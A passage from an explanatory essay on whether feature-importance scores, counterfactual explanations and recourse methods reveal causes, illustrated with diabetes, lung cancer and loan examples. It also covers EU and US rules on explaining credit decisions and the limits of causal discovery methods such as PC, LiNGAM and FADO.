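| Only that the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrates | 15% |
| Only that the reading is 135 | 37% |
| A reading of 135 after 20 grams | 99.9% |
| A reading of 135 after 60 grams | 66% |
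| A reading of 135 after 100 grams | 0.3% |

The Shapley value for carbohydrates averages two changes in the probability. Learning that breakfast contained 100 grams of carbohydrates doesn't change the probability if the glucose reading is still unknown, but lowers it from 37% to 0.3% if the reading is already known. The average change is about −0.18, so a large breakfast gets a strongly negative score.

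A doctor who hears about the breakfast should worry less about diabetes, so the negative score is correct as a description of good diagnosis, but it would be absurd as a claim about what causes diabetes. That mistake would be harder to spot in Martin and Haufe's next example, which simulates patients whose body mass index (BMI) raises their risk of diabetes and includes two measures of blood sugar as features. BMI has a positive score when considered alone, but its overall Shapley value is negative because most of the average comes from cases where the blood sugar measures are already known. A reader could wrongly conclude that being heavier protects people from diabetes.

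Martin and Haufe's solution, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, changes how the calculation treats the other features. To score feature X in the context of a set of features S, they use

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the outcome. An ordinary conditional score has S in place of do(S). If we *set* a patient's glucose to 135, for example with an infusion, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Learning about breakfast then tells us nothing about diabetes, and carbohydrates score zero. Glucose keeps a positive score, and knowing about breakfast makes that score more precise. In the second example, the score for BMI becomes positive.

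cc-Shapley values remove the bias from colliders, but they still don't measure effects on the outcome. In the diabetes simulation, glucose gets a high score even though lowering it would not cure the disease, and in the lung cancer example, stained fingers would also keep a nonzero score. Martin and Haufe allow this on purpose because they want to know which features are informative. If they also intervened on the scored feature, glucose and carbohydrates would both get zero. The method also requires a causal graph and two fitted models for every combination of feature and context, and its scores no longer add up to the model's total output.

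### What a score of zero means

The meaning of a zero score depends on which kind of importance is zero. Raskutti and colleagues use "null importance" for a precise statement that a feature does not matter, and they distinguish functional, statistical, predictive and causal versions. One version can hold for a feature while another does not, so they work out conditions under which pairs of versions agree.

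| Notions | Sufficient conditions for agreement | An example of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Functional and conditional | The features determine the outcome exactly, and no feature can be worked out from the others | A model averages two identical columns. It uses both, but neither adds information to the other. |
| Predictive and conditional | The type of model can represent the true relationship, and training rewards accurate probabilities | The outcome is the square of X, and the features are X and X². A linear model needs X², although X already contains the same information. |
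| Marginal and causal | Someone assigned the feature at random | Ice cream sales and drownings |

(The first pair also requires some smoothness conditions.) Marginal and conditional importance can disagree even when the features are independent. Suppose the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it.

Randomisation is the only condition in the table that connects a score to causes. Better models and more data help with the second row, but they don't turn a conditional score into a causal one. If peer pressure causes smoking and smoking causes cancer, even a perfect model would give peer pressure no conditional importance.

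Raskutti and colleagues built ten kinds of simulated data to show how much this matters in practice. In one, an unmeasured variable drives each feature and the outcome, so six features are important in every sense except the causal one. In another, the features form chains, and the early links are important causally and marginally but not conditionally, predictively or functionally. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its features, rated the early links as important. Raskutti and colleagues count this against SAGE when the target is conditional importance, but it is useful to someone looking for causes.

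A method can also return zero for a feature that the model uses. If a model multiplies two independent features, and one of them averages zero, then changing the other raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others, so the average change is zero. Shapley values can cancel in a similar way.

A feature can also get a nonzero importance score when it has no relation to the outcome. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated data in which two of the five features were near copies of each other and had no relation to the outcome. A linear model that explained over 99% of the variation learned to add 0.36 times one copy and subtract 0.36 times the other. These two terms cancel in the unshuffled data. When permutation importance shuffled one copy, they stopped cancelling and the error rose, so both irrelevant features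 looked important.

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) sets out what researchers can conclude from feature importance scores when they study how brain activity leads to a person's response. If a feature of the activity has no association with the response, it is not a cause. But when a model predicts the response from all the features together, whether it uses a particular feature does not establish whether that feature is a cause.

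### When a model's response matches a real effect

Sometimes the model's response does equal the causal effect. Suppose we set feature X to the value x for everyone, leave each person's other features Z as they were, and average the model's outputs:

average output at x = (1/n) Σ f(x, zᵢ)

A graph of this average against x is called a partial dependence plot. The formula is the same as one that researchers use to adjust for confounders, so the result equals the expected outcome under do(X = x) when these conditions hold:

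- The model's predictions are accurate, including for combinations of x and Z that are uncommon. The data therefore need to contain such combinations.
- Z accounts for all the common causes of X and the outcome.
- Z contains nothing that X affects, and no collider that would create a new link between X and the outcome.

The regression of drownings on ice cream sales fails the second condition until someone adds temperature. The model of subscriptions fails the second condition for discounts and the third for sales calls. If the only problem is that Z contains mediators, the plot still shows a causal effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which leave out any part of the effect that passes through other features.

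Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask a less demanding question: when does a nonzero response show that a feature is a direct cause at all? They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, keep the others fixed, and average the change in output. They prove that this average is nonzero for direct causes, and only for direct causes, under four conditions:

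- The model matches the true probabilities in the data.
- The data and the causal graph contain the same independences, which is meant to rule out coincidental cancellations.
- No relevant variable is unmeasured.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome, directly or indirectly.

An analyst only has to know that no feature comes after the outcome, which is often easy to check, and doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. A biologist, for example, may know that genes affect the production of a protein without knowing how the genes affect each other. But indirect causes always score zero, so peer pressure would be missing from the explanation even if every condition held.

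In simulations with no hidden variables, over 90% of the true direct causes had nonzero responses. When Cheng and colleagues hid direct causes that had no measured stand-in, the figure fell to between 69% and 86%. Both figures appear to be the share of true causes found, in which case they would not count variables wrongly identified as causes.

They also tested hidden causes that did have a stand-in among the features, and the figure stayed above 80%. But they count finding the stand-in as a success, which is too generous for anyone who plans to intervene. If nobody records smoking, stained fingers are a stand-in for it. The model will use them to predict cancer, but cleaning people's hands won't prevent it. The same problem explains why bug reports looked so good in the subscription example.

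The condition about hidden variables is the hardest to satisfy, because the data can't show that nothing is missing. Companies and hospitals usually lack the full list of causes that a researcher has in a simulation.

### Debugging and suggesting hypotheses

Importance scores are still useful for the many purposes that don't require knowing causes in the world. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a blood test is necessary for a good prediction, or whether cheaper tests carry the same information. The doctor can use conditional importance to answer this question, but not to decide how to treat the disease, since treating a symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

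Debugging is probably the strongest case. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics*, a medical review, recommends explanations as a way to catch errors, spurious correlations and data leakage before a hospital uses a model. Leakage means the training data include information that won't be available when the model makes a prediction. For example, a record of chemotherapy would predict lung cancer extremely well, but only because doctors order the treatment after the diagnosis. Developers would notice the problem from chemotherapy's high importance score, even without a causal graph.

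Scores can also help people choose between models. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict the cost of damage to a car in simulated insurance data. Both were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest responses all described direct causes, namely damage to the car and theft. In the random forest, only three of the top six did. An insurer who knew the direct causes might reasonably prefer the logistic regression, especially if conditions were likely to change.

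Martin and Haufe object that debugging needs causal knowledge too. A developer who sees a negative score for carbohydrates can't tell from the score whether the model has picked up a false pattern or is making a sensible correction. If she removes the feature, the predicted chance of diabetes for the patient who ate 100 grams and has a reading of 135 rises from 0.3% to 37%. This is a good objection to deleting features because their scores look strange, but a weaker one to using scores to decide what to investigate, as Dillon and colleagues do. They treat the surprising scores for bugs and discounts as a reason to check the data and then talk to business partners, whose explanation reveals the hidden confounder. They also group features that carry overlapping information, which suggests adjusting for usage and upgrades when studying advertising.

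Scientists can use scores in a similar way to choose experiments. Raskutti and colleagues describe geneticists who train a model to predict a disease, then use importance scores to pick which molecules to alter in the laboratory. A false lead wastes one experiment, which will show that the lead was false. A real cause with a score of zero is a worse problem, because nobody will test it. For this purpose, it may be better to rank features by how well each one predicts on its own. In the lung cancer example, that would keep peer pressure on the list, along with stained fingers and coughing. This ranking would still miss causes that work only in combination, like the two coins.

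## What causal information would an AI system have to supply?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, he may want to know why, what he could do about it, and whether he would in fact have repaid. These questions need different amounts of causal information, as a small example shows. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 80, where

score = income + 2 × savings

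The applicant earns 40 and has saved 10, so he scores 60 and the bank refuses him. His savings depend on his income, much as in the first section:

savings := 0.5 × income + u

Here u stands for all the other influences on a person's savings. Half of this applicant's income is 20, but he has saved only 10, so his u is −10, perhaps because of a costly illness.

### Five ingredients

Besides the bank's model, a system that could answer any causal question about this loan would need five things:

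- The right variables: these include whatever the applicant can change and whatever that change affects. If he can earn more only by moving to a new employer, and the bank also counts years in the current job, then a causal model with only income and savings leaves out the reason his plan might fail.
- The causal graph, including hidden common causes: people with higher incomes may have more savings because pay produces savings, or because wealthy parents help with both. The data could look the same either way, but only in the first case would a pay rise increase his savings.
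- The strength and form of each effect: suppose that each person saves a fixed multiple of income, which for this man is 0.25. This fits his figures as well as the equation above does. But if his income rose to 50, he would have savings of 12.5 instead of 15 and a score of 75 instead of 80, and the bank would still refuse him.
- The unobserved circumstances of the particular case: here, this is the applicant's u.
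- A foil: this is the alternative that a why-question has in mind.

Personal circumstances matter most for questions about what would have happened anyway. Suppose a perfect experiment showed that 10 of every 100 borrowers default if they keep their jobs, and 30 of every 100 default if they lose them. If one borrower lost his job and defaulted, would he have defaulted anyway? Of the 30 who default after losing their jobs, at most 10 would also have defaulted if they had kept them. It could be none, if the people who default while employed are a different group. So the chance that he would have defaulted anyway is somewhere between zero and one third, and repeating the experiment won't narrow that range. We would have to know more about him, such as whether he was already behind on his payments.

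The foil can change the answer even when everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant's neighbour earns 40 and has saved 20, and his colleague earns 60 and has saved 10. Both score 80, so the bank approves both. If the applicant asks why the bank approved his neighbour and not him, the answer is savings, but if he asks about his colleague, the answer is income.

| Question | The model | Variables and graph | Strength and form of effects | Personal circumstances | Foil |
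|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs did the model use? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Why did the bank refuse me? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Which inputs would have got me approved? | Yes | No | No | No | In the question |
| What can I do to get approved? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the question |
| Would fewer borrowers default if they all earned more? | No | Yes | Yes | No | In the question |
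| Would this borrower have defaulted anyway, had he kept his job? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the question |

A bank can answer the first three questions by running its own model, once it knows the foil. The answers to the other three also depend on how things work outside the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

"Had your income been 60, we would have approved you" is a counterfactual explanation. The usual way to find one is to search for the input closest to the applicant's own that gets a different decision. Karimi and colleagues write the search as a minimisation:

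minimise dist(x, applicant) over all plausible x, subject to model(x) ≠ model(applicant)

"Plausible" can mean, for example, that x resembles people in the data. Our applicant would reach 80 with 20 more in income or 10 more in savings. Which of these is closer depends on the measure of distance, so whoever chooses the measure also chooses which explanation he receives. The change in savings is smaller in dollars, but the change in income is smaller in percentage terms, because his income would rise by 50% while his savings would have to double.

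Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use a different version that looks for sets of features instead of nearby points. They replace the applicant's values for some features with default values, such as the average, and run the model again. A set of features is an explanation if it meets two conditions:

- Causal: replacing the whole set changes the decision.
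- Irreducible: replacing only some of the set does not.

Suppose the average applicant earns 60 and has saved 30. Giving our applicant the average income raises his score to 80, and giving him the average savings raises it to 100. So his income is one explanation and his savings are another. The two together are not a third explanation, because either is enough alone.

Like the nearest-point version, this covers only what causes the model's decision, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge.

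### What importance weights leave out

We can compare this with Shapley values for the same applicant. His score is 60 points below the average score of 120, and the interventional Shapley values attribute 20 of those points to income and 40 to savings. These numbers don't tell him whether a change in income alone would be enough. That depends on the bank's threshold, which doesn't enter the calculation:

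| Threshold | Shapley values (income, savings) | Which average values would get him approved? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20, −40 | Either income or savings |
| 100 | −20, −40 | Savings |
| 110 | −20, −40 | Only both together |

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score doesn't solve the problem. They constructed three decision rules that give identical weights but respond differently to changes. To restate these abstract rules in terms of card fraud, suppose a bank has flagged a night-time payment at a foreign casino.

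| The bank flags a payment if it is | Weight of "abroad" | Weight of "casino" | Weight of "night" | What would have avoided the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, at a casino, or both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Changing both "abroad" and "casino" |
| Both abroad and at a casino | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Changing either of these |
| By day, abroad or at a casino but not both; at night, both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Changing any one of the three |

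The third rule is odd, but complex models can learn interactions like this. The time of day has a weight of zero, even though the bank would not have flagged the same payment during the day. Adding "night" turns the flag on in two of the six orders in which the features can be added, turns it off in two, and does nothing in the other two, so its average effect is zero.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also studied 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a platform where people invest in other people's loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. For four refused applicants, SHAP ranked the size of the loan as the most important feature. But the first applicant had six counterfactual explanations and the fourth had fifteen, and they shared only one, that the loan was too large. A below-average income was an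 explanation by itself for the fourth applicant, but for the first it was an explanation only in combination with something else, such as a short credit history.

They then limited the fourth applicant's explanation to loan size and income, the two things she could plausibly change. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one alone would have reversed the refusal. When they made the simulated lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, she would have had to change both to be approved, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

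This is good evidence that weights are the wrong tool for telling someone what would flip a decision, but weaker evidence that counterfactual explanations are a good one. Fifteen explanations are a lot to read, and how people interpret even one is a separate problem. The explanations also depend on the choice of default values, which is in effect a choice of foil. The first applicant had asked for about $16,000 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than one would expect from approved applicants who were otherwise similar. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues used the second comparison, loan size no longer appeared in any explanation, and the only one left was that her income was $32,568 too low.

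Some explanations also describe changes that nobody could make. One of the first applicant's six explanations combined her income with the lower end of her credit-score band, and another combined it with the upper end, although both ends belong to one credit score. A third combined income with the monthly instalment. Every loan in the sample had the same interest rate and duration, so she could not have lowered the instalment without borrowing less. To avoid such explanations, the lender would need better variables (one credit score instead of two) and an arrow from loan size to instalment.

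### Recourse

Recourse is advice on what a person can do to get a different decision. It may seem that a counterfactual explanation already provides this, but Karimi and colleagues object that it tells people where they need to get to and not how to get there. They propose searching over actions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(action) over all feasible actions, subject to model(applicant after the action) ≠ model(applicant now)

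We can work out the result of an action the same way we worked out the counterfactual in the first section. We keep the applicant's u at −10, set his income to a new value, and compute his savings from the equation.

| | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Income rises by 20, savings stay fixed | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Income rises by 10, savings respond | 50 | 15 | 80 |
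| Income rises by 20, savings respond | 60 | 20 | 100 |

If he follows the counterfactual explanation, he will look for a pay rise of 20. But a rise of 10 is enough, because half of it goes into savings, and savings count double. He would end up with the explanation's income of 60 and savings of 10 only if he saved none of the extra money.

Karimi and colleagues give a similar example with an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. In the nearest counterfactual explanations, the applicant has either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 in savings, and the two together are enough.

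In both examples the counterfactual explanation recommends more change than necessary, but an explanation can also recommend a change that doesn't work. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers choosing where to plant rice. An explanation might indicate that a field at a higher altitude would have a better predicted yield. But higher fields are colder, by perhaps 1°C for every 100 metres, so moving might not improve the predicted yield at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual explanation will produce the situation it describes only if those features affect no others.

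The causal method requires that we know every equation, that there are no hidden confounders, and that we can work out each person's unobserved influences from the features. The relationships must also stay the same between the advice and the next application. Kaddour and colleagues note that the assumption of no hidden confounding can be unrealistic, and describe one method that only bounds the expected effect of an action.

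A wrong causal model can leave the applicant worse off than no causal model. Suppose income and savings are correlated only because wealthy parents help with both. If he gets the rise of 10 that the causal method recommends, his savings stay at 10, he scores 70, and the bank refuses him again. The simpler advice, to earn 20 more, would work both in this case and in the original one. It would fail only if higher pay came with lower savings, for example because the better job was in a more expensive city. A bank that isn't sure of the graph might therefore do better to recommend the larger rise and mention that a smaller one could be enough.

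The equation also leaves out time. Extra pay turns into savings over months or years, and by then the bank may have a new model or a higher threshold.

### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

So far, the applicant has only wanted a different decision. Suppose, as in the first section, that repayment depends only on income. The applicant could borrow 10 from his brother, leave it in his account until the bank checks his balance, and then give it back. This would raise his score to 80 and get him approved, but he would be no more likely to repay the loan. A pay rise of 10 would also get him approved, and could make him more likely to repay.

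Both actions count as recourse if the only aim is to change the model's output. To tell them apart, we need a causal graph that includes repayment, with an arrow to it from income and none from savings. In the lung cancer example, cough medicine would likewise lower the predicted risk without lowering the actual risk.

An applicant who needs money urgently might prefer the loan from his brother. But the bank and anyone who cares about his interests have good reason not to recommend it, because a loan he can't repay may leave him worse off than a refusal. If many people followed the advice, the model would also become less reliable, since savings would no longer be as good a sign of income.

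Some actions improve the outcome without changing the decision. A course in managing money might make the applicant more likely to repay, but the bank's model has no feature that would reflect it.

### Do counterfactual explanations identify causes?

An applicant may want to contest a bank's refusal instead of meeting its terms, for example because he suspects it depended on his race. He then needs to know what caused the model to refuse him. Chou and colleagues doubted that counterfactual explanations provide this information, since researchers had not developed them from a theory of causation. One philosophical reply is to apply such a theory to the model itself.

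Woodward's theory defines causes by what interventions would change. Under this theory, an input to a model is a direct cause of the decision if some possible change to that input would change the decision while the other inputs stay fixed.

A correct counterfactual explanation always gives some true causal information about the model. If an explanation changes a single input and the decision flips, that input is a cause of the decision under Woodward's definition. Many explanations change several inputs at once, but we can treat the group as one variable with many possible values, and it then meets the definition in the same way. Each input in the group counts as part of a cause.

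Second, this information may be incomplete. Woodward's definition covers *any* possible change to an input, while the usual search returns only the nearest changes. Our applicant's income and savings both caused the refusal. If the bank measures distance in dollars and reports only the nearest change, he will hear about his savings but not his income.

This is more serious when the missing cause is race. A dishonest bank could keep race out of every explanation by choosing a distance measure on which a change of race is always larger than a change of income or savings. An honest bank could get the same result by accident. Developers often exclude race, sex and age from counterfactual explanations because nobody can act on them. That makes sense for recourse, but it removes the information a person would need to show discrimination.

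The proposed solution would give people two lists. One would contain every cause of the decision, including inputs that matter only in combination, with a guarantee that nothing is missing. The other would contain changes they could realistically make. A searchable database could keep the first list manageable.

The first part of the argument seems right, but the notion of "part of a cause" is too broad. If a model ignored shoe size, changing income and shoe size together could still flip its decision, so shoe size would count as part of a cause. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' irreducibility condition would exclude shoe size, because changing income alone flips the decision.

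The complete list may also require too much computation. The twelve features in the Lending Club model form 4,095 different groups, each with many possible combinations of values. Someone who suspects discrimination would often need only a narrower search that varies race, alone and together with other inputs, and checks whether the decision ever changes. Even a complete list would cover only the causes of the model's decision. If the model uses postcode but not race, and race influences where people live, the list would include postcode but not race.

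### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can't just tell an applicant that his score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

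For a score that adds up separate factors, this is the same calculation as an interventional Shapley value. Our applicant is 40 points below average on savings and 20 below on income, so the bank would list savings first. The commentary also lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice could comply without telling him how much more he needed or whether a change in income alone would be enough.

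European law may require more. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although it had actually assessed her as unable to afford the contract. An Austrian court decided that this information did not explain how the firm had reached its assessment.

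A second Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose. An expert had recommended giving her the mathematical formula, along with her value for each factor. The Court of Justice held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions like this one, mainly so that they can contest them. But neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

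That is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court of Justice suggests it but does not require it. It also concerns a change in the *data*, so a bank could provide it by changing the inputs to its model, without a causal model of the applicant's life.

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right for decisions that a person or company makes based on an AI system's output. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other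 EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is not clear whether people can use this right yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so read literally, Article 86 already applies. But legislators also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system in the legal sense, and so owes no explanation under Article 86. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The recital that explains this does not mention Article 86.

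It is also unsettled how much an explanation under Article 86 has to contain. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply here, because in both laws the point of an explanation is to let people exercise their other rights. This argument about purpose is reasonable, but a lender might reply that a list of principal reasons, like the American one, already gives the "main elements of the decision".

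Even on BEUC's reading, nothing in these laws clearly entitles our applicant to causal recourse. He might learn that he would have been approved with an income of 60. For him to learn that a pay rise of 10 could be enough, someone would have to tell him how his income affects his savings.

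## Why is causal information hard to obtain from data?

A bank may not be able to learn how income affects savings from its records of past applicants, because very different causal models can produce exactly the same records.

### Different causes, identical data

Let X be income and Y be savings, each measured in standard deviations from its average. In all three models below, the variables are normally distributed and the noise terms are independent.

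- Income affects savings. X has a variance of 1, and Y := 0.6X + noise with a variance of 0.64.
- Savings affect income, perhaps because they pay for training. Y has a variance of 1, and X := 0.6Y + noise with a variance of 0.64.
- Family wealth, which nobody recorded, affects both. Wealth W has a variance of 1, X := √0.6 W + noise with a variance of 0.4, and Y := √0.6 W + separate noise with the same variance.

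In all three models, income and savings have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For normal variables like these, those numbers determine the whole distribution of the data. Researchers call such models observationally equivalent, and data on more applicants would not help tell them apart. But if someone set every applicant's income to one standard deviation above average, written do(X = 1), average savings (Y) would rise to 0.6 in the first model and stay at 0 in the other two.

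Flaxman and colleagues calculate how much error this ambiguity makes unavoidable. They take the feature intervention effect from the first section, with the high and low settings one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean, and divide it by the outcome's standard deviation. The scaled effect is 1.2 in the first model and 0 in the second. An estimate of 1.2 is correct if the first model is true but has a squared error of 1.44 if the second is. An estimate of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36 in either case, and no method that uses only observations can guarantee a smaller error.

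The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, shows that this problem is general. For every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. One way to build the second model is to replace all the arrows between variables with a single hidden cause, like the family wealth above. Similarly, for almost every model, even the results of all possible experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. Here, "almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

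The theorem also covers data with no correlation at all. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common types of patient:

| Does the patient get the treatment? | Does the patient recover? | Would the patient recover with treatment? | Without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

A treatment can help patients even when treated and untreated patients recover at the same rate. Suppose half of each group recovers, but the only patients who would benefit from the treatment are in the untreated group. Treating everyone could then raise the overall recovery rate to three quarters.

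Unlimited data would not solve the problem. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of models in which the information missing about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinitely many observations. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, but some of the causal information has to come from assumptions or experiments.

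### Which assumptions restore the answer?

Causal discovery uses data and assumptions to infer a causal graph. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or once some of the other variables are known. It then looks for colliders, which are variables that two arrows point into. In the diabetes example, breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become dependent once we know the patient's blood glucose. This pattern arises only if both arrows point into glucose, so PC can infer both directions.

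We often can't tell from data alone which variables cause which. Stained fingers and lung cancer are related, but the relationship disappears once we know whether a person smokes. This pattern fits a graph in which smoking causes both, but it fits equally well if stained fingers cause smoking and smoking causes cancer, or if cancer causes smoking and smoking stains the fingers. The PC algorithm would therefore leave the directions of the arrows undetermined. Given data on only income and savings, it could report only that the two are linked.

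Even this much depends on two strong assumptions. The first, causal sufficiency, means that no common causes are hidden. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of it inevitable, since nobody can observe every variable. The second, faithfulness, means that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. This fails if two effects cancel. Suppose a higher salary adds to savings but also leads people to move to an expensive city, which reduces their savings by the same amount. Salary and savings would look unrelated, and PC would delete the real arrow from salary to savings. The treatment in the table above would disappear in the same way.

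Other methods find directions by making assumptions about the noise. LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that every effect is a straight line, that the noise is independent and does *not* follow a normal distribution, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. The four equally common kinds of applicant from the first section show why this helps. We can fit the best straight line in each direction and look at the errors:

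| Income | Savings | Error in predicting savings from income | Error in predicting income from savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | +$10,000 | −$20,000 |
| $80,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 | +$20,000 |
| $80,000 | $50,000 | +$10,000 | $0 |

When we predict savings from income, the errors are the same size at both incomes, as they should be if the other influences on savings are independent of income. When we predict income from savings, the errors are large for people with $30,000 in savings and zero for everyone else. So if one variable causes the other, and the effect is linear with independent noise, income must be the cause. With normal distributions, the errors would be unrelated to the predictor in both directions, so this method fails for the three models at the start of this section.

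A related method allows curved effects and assumes only that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. This usually reveals the direction of causation too, with some exceptions, such as linear effects with normally distributed noise.

The methods can still be wrong when the data look perfect. Suppose family wealth completely determines people's income and also adds to their savings. The four rows above could look the same, and LiNGAM would give the wrong result that higher income increases savings. Some versions of LiNGAM allow for hidden causes, but they need other assumptions. *Differentiable Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Models Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes one that requires all the noise to come from one particular family of distributions.

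Analysts can check some of these assumptions. If the errors depend on the predictor in both directions, at least one assumption is false, although the test doesn't show whether the problem is a curved relationship or a hidden cause. Real tables also contain many yes-or-no features, such as whether someone owns a home, and *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) points out that additive noise is not well defined for a yes-or-no cause.

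Other assumptions are hard even to judge. Researchers have proved that we can recover the whole graph from normally distributed data if every noise term has the same variance. But we could make the noise variances equal in either of the first two models by changing the units. If we multiplied savings by 1.25, both noise terms in the first model would have a variance of 1, and we would conclude that income causes savings. If we multiplied income by 1.25 instead, we would conclude that savings cause income. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) argues that faithfulness is untestable, and that researchers have "no principled means to decide between identifiability assumptions other than mathematical beauty".

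### FADO: learning effects from simulations

Flaxman and colleagues (November 2026) take a different approach, called FADO, which stands for Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators. Instead of choosing one set of assumptions, they train a neural network on many simulated worlds in which they know the answer:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random from 11 families. Some have straight-line effects, some have curves, and some have hidden confounders or a mix of continuous and yes-or-no features.
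2. Use it to simulate a table of data with 512 rows.
3. Calculate each feature's true effect on the outcome from the equations.
4. Train the network to predict those effects from the table alone.

Training takes 150,000 rounds, or about 15 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The network can then take a new table with 3 to 15 features and estimate all their effects in about a second on a laptop, without a causal graph or a fitted predictive model. A later version handles 64 features.

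FADO is still subject to the causal hierarchy theorem. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal version of FADO would output an average of the effects in all the simulated models that fit the table, weighted by how likely each model is under the training mix. This average approaches the true effect as the table grows if and only if those models agree on the effect. Given unlimited data from the first two models above, and equal weights, the ideal FADO would output 0.6, which is wrong for both. So FADO also relies on assumptions, which enter through the choice of simulations.

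The main test used 500 new simulated models of each kind. The numbers below are correlations between each method's scores and the true effects, where 1 is perfect. Each model had five features unless the table lists another number.

| Method | Linear, normal noise | Linear, other noise | Same, 13 features | Polynomial | Neural network | Hidden confounder | Mixed types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
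| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Double machine learning | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Plain correlation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Permutation importance | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

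LiNGAM is essentially perfect when its assumptions hold, but falls to 0.39 when the noise is normal and to 0.31 when the effects follow small neural networks. SHAP ranges from 0.34 to 0.64 and never does better than the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome. One reason is that SHAP assigns too little importance to causes that act through another feature, such as peer pressure in the lung cancer example.

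FADO's results are impressive, but the comparison favours it because the test models came from the same 11 families as the training models. Double machine learning is also at a disadvantage because it is designed for one treatment chosen in advance, and here it had to treat each feature as the treatment in turn. FADO is weakest in the two columns where the data don't determine the answer, normal noise and hidden confounders. In a separate test with hidden confounders, FADO scored 0.80 and a method that started from the true causal model scored 0.94, which suggests roughly how much the missing information would help.

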